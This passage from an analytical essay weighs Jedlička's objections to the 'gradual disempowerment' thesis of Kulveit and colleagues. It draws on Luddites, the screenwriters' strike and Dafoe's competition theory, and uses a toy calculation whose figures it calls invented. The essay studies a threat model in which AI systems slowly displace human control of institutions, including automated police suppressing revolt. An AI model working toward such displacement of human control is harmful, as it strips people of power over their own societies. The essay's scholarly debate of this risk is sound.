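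This does change the forecast, and it adds a new definition. But Jedlička based it on sociologists such as Merton and Ralf Dahrendorf, a theorist of class conflict, and took from Winner only the view he was arguing against. Winner had made a very similar complaint about Ellul. Winner and Jedlička both began with the Luddites and objected to a theory of technology that did not allow for effective opposition, though Winner wanted practical advice and Jedlička wanted better scenarios.

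Jedlička's forecast is also hard to disprove, as Marcuse's two hypotheses were, because it allows for very different outcomes. A revolt might stop AI, or the authorities might suppress it and emerge stronger. Society might also spend a long time on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe before any revolt broke out. Jedlička offered his framework to widen the range of scenarios and did not claim that it could predict which would happen. That is reasonable, but it gives him little basis for calling gradual disempowerment unlikely.

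The writers Jedlička criticised had considered resistance. Krook, whom he also mentions, expected little of it because people so readily give up liberty for convenience. Kulveit and colleagues thought that automated police and soldiers could put down a revolt that human ones might have joined. Jedlička noted this but thought they had treated conflict only in passing. However, their point about police and soldiers follows directly from their main argument about institutions' need for people.

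His examples fit that argument quite well. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, and the soldiers obeyed orders. The screenwriters did much better. After a strike of almost five months, the studios agreed, among other things, not to require writers to use AI. The studios still needed scripts and could not yet get good ones from a machine.

A rough calculation shows how much the opposition's strength depends on timing. Suppose the number of people with a grievance rises with the share of work AI has taken over, while their power to act on it depends on the share people still do. Multiplying the two shares gives a simple measure of that strength.

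| Share of work done by AI | Share done by people | Strength of opposition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.09 |

If opponents need a strength of 0.16 to change course, they can succeed only while AI does between 20 and 80 per cent of the work. If AI takes over another 5 per cent of all work each year, they have twelve years. At 30 per cent a year, they have two years, which is little time to build a movement and win an election. If they need a strength of more than 0.25, they cannot succeed at any point. The figures are invented, and people can vote without having a job, but the example suggests that Jedlička's objection is strongest when disempowerment is gradual.

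The social singularity could improve the opponents' chances, because people who expect to lose their jobs can strike while they still have them. In the calculation, this would raise the opposition's strength in the early years, when people still do most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this and treat it as a reason to act soon.

### Would competition defeat the opposition?

Jedlička took from the historian Alex Roland the idea that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Dafoe's theory of competition, published eleven years before Jedlička's paper, offers a further answer, which is that competition forces people through the door. Jedlička cites the article that sets out this theory, but only for its account of determinism.

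On this theory, opposition can be widespread, and can even win in one country, without changing the result. Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain had many local power stations, which Hughes thought suited the country's idea of democracy because local communities could control them. The arrangement lasted until the Second World War, when it became too expensive and the country turned to a more national system, without anyone having to persuade the British that they had been wrong about democracy.

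Jedlička strengthened this answer by stressing how much countries differ. He expected the European Union to be better at protecting workers from AI, the Chinese government to control it tightly, and the United States to leave its companies mostly free. He doubted that they would all adopt the same rules. Each government then has reason to worry that its own restrictions will help somebody else. A successful movement in Brussels could leave Europe poorer and more dependent on American AI without slowing AI much.

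Jedlička and Dafoe also disagree about how much early choices matter. Jedlička thought a single decision could set the course of a technology for a long time, as when Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846. In the interview, Dafoe said people probably overstate such cases, because the costs and benefits of a technology would usually have led to much the same outcome. Both can be right about the railways, since Parliament determined the gauge but Britain would have had railways whatever Parliament decided. The choice between open and closed AI models, one of Jedlička's examples, may be like the choice of gauge, since companies could replace their workers with either.

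The competition argument has its own weaknesses. In Dafoe's main example, Japan held out for about 200 years, and even a tenth of that would be very valuable to people trying to make AI safe. Governments could also agree to hold back together, so that none would fall behind the others.

Two governments may each race to build AI only because each expects the other to, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect a run on it. Jedlička could treat such a race as another self-fulfilling prophecy, which a convincing agreement might end. Dafoe could answer that some rivals would race anyway, and that a government that stops to find out may not be able to catch up.
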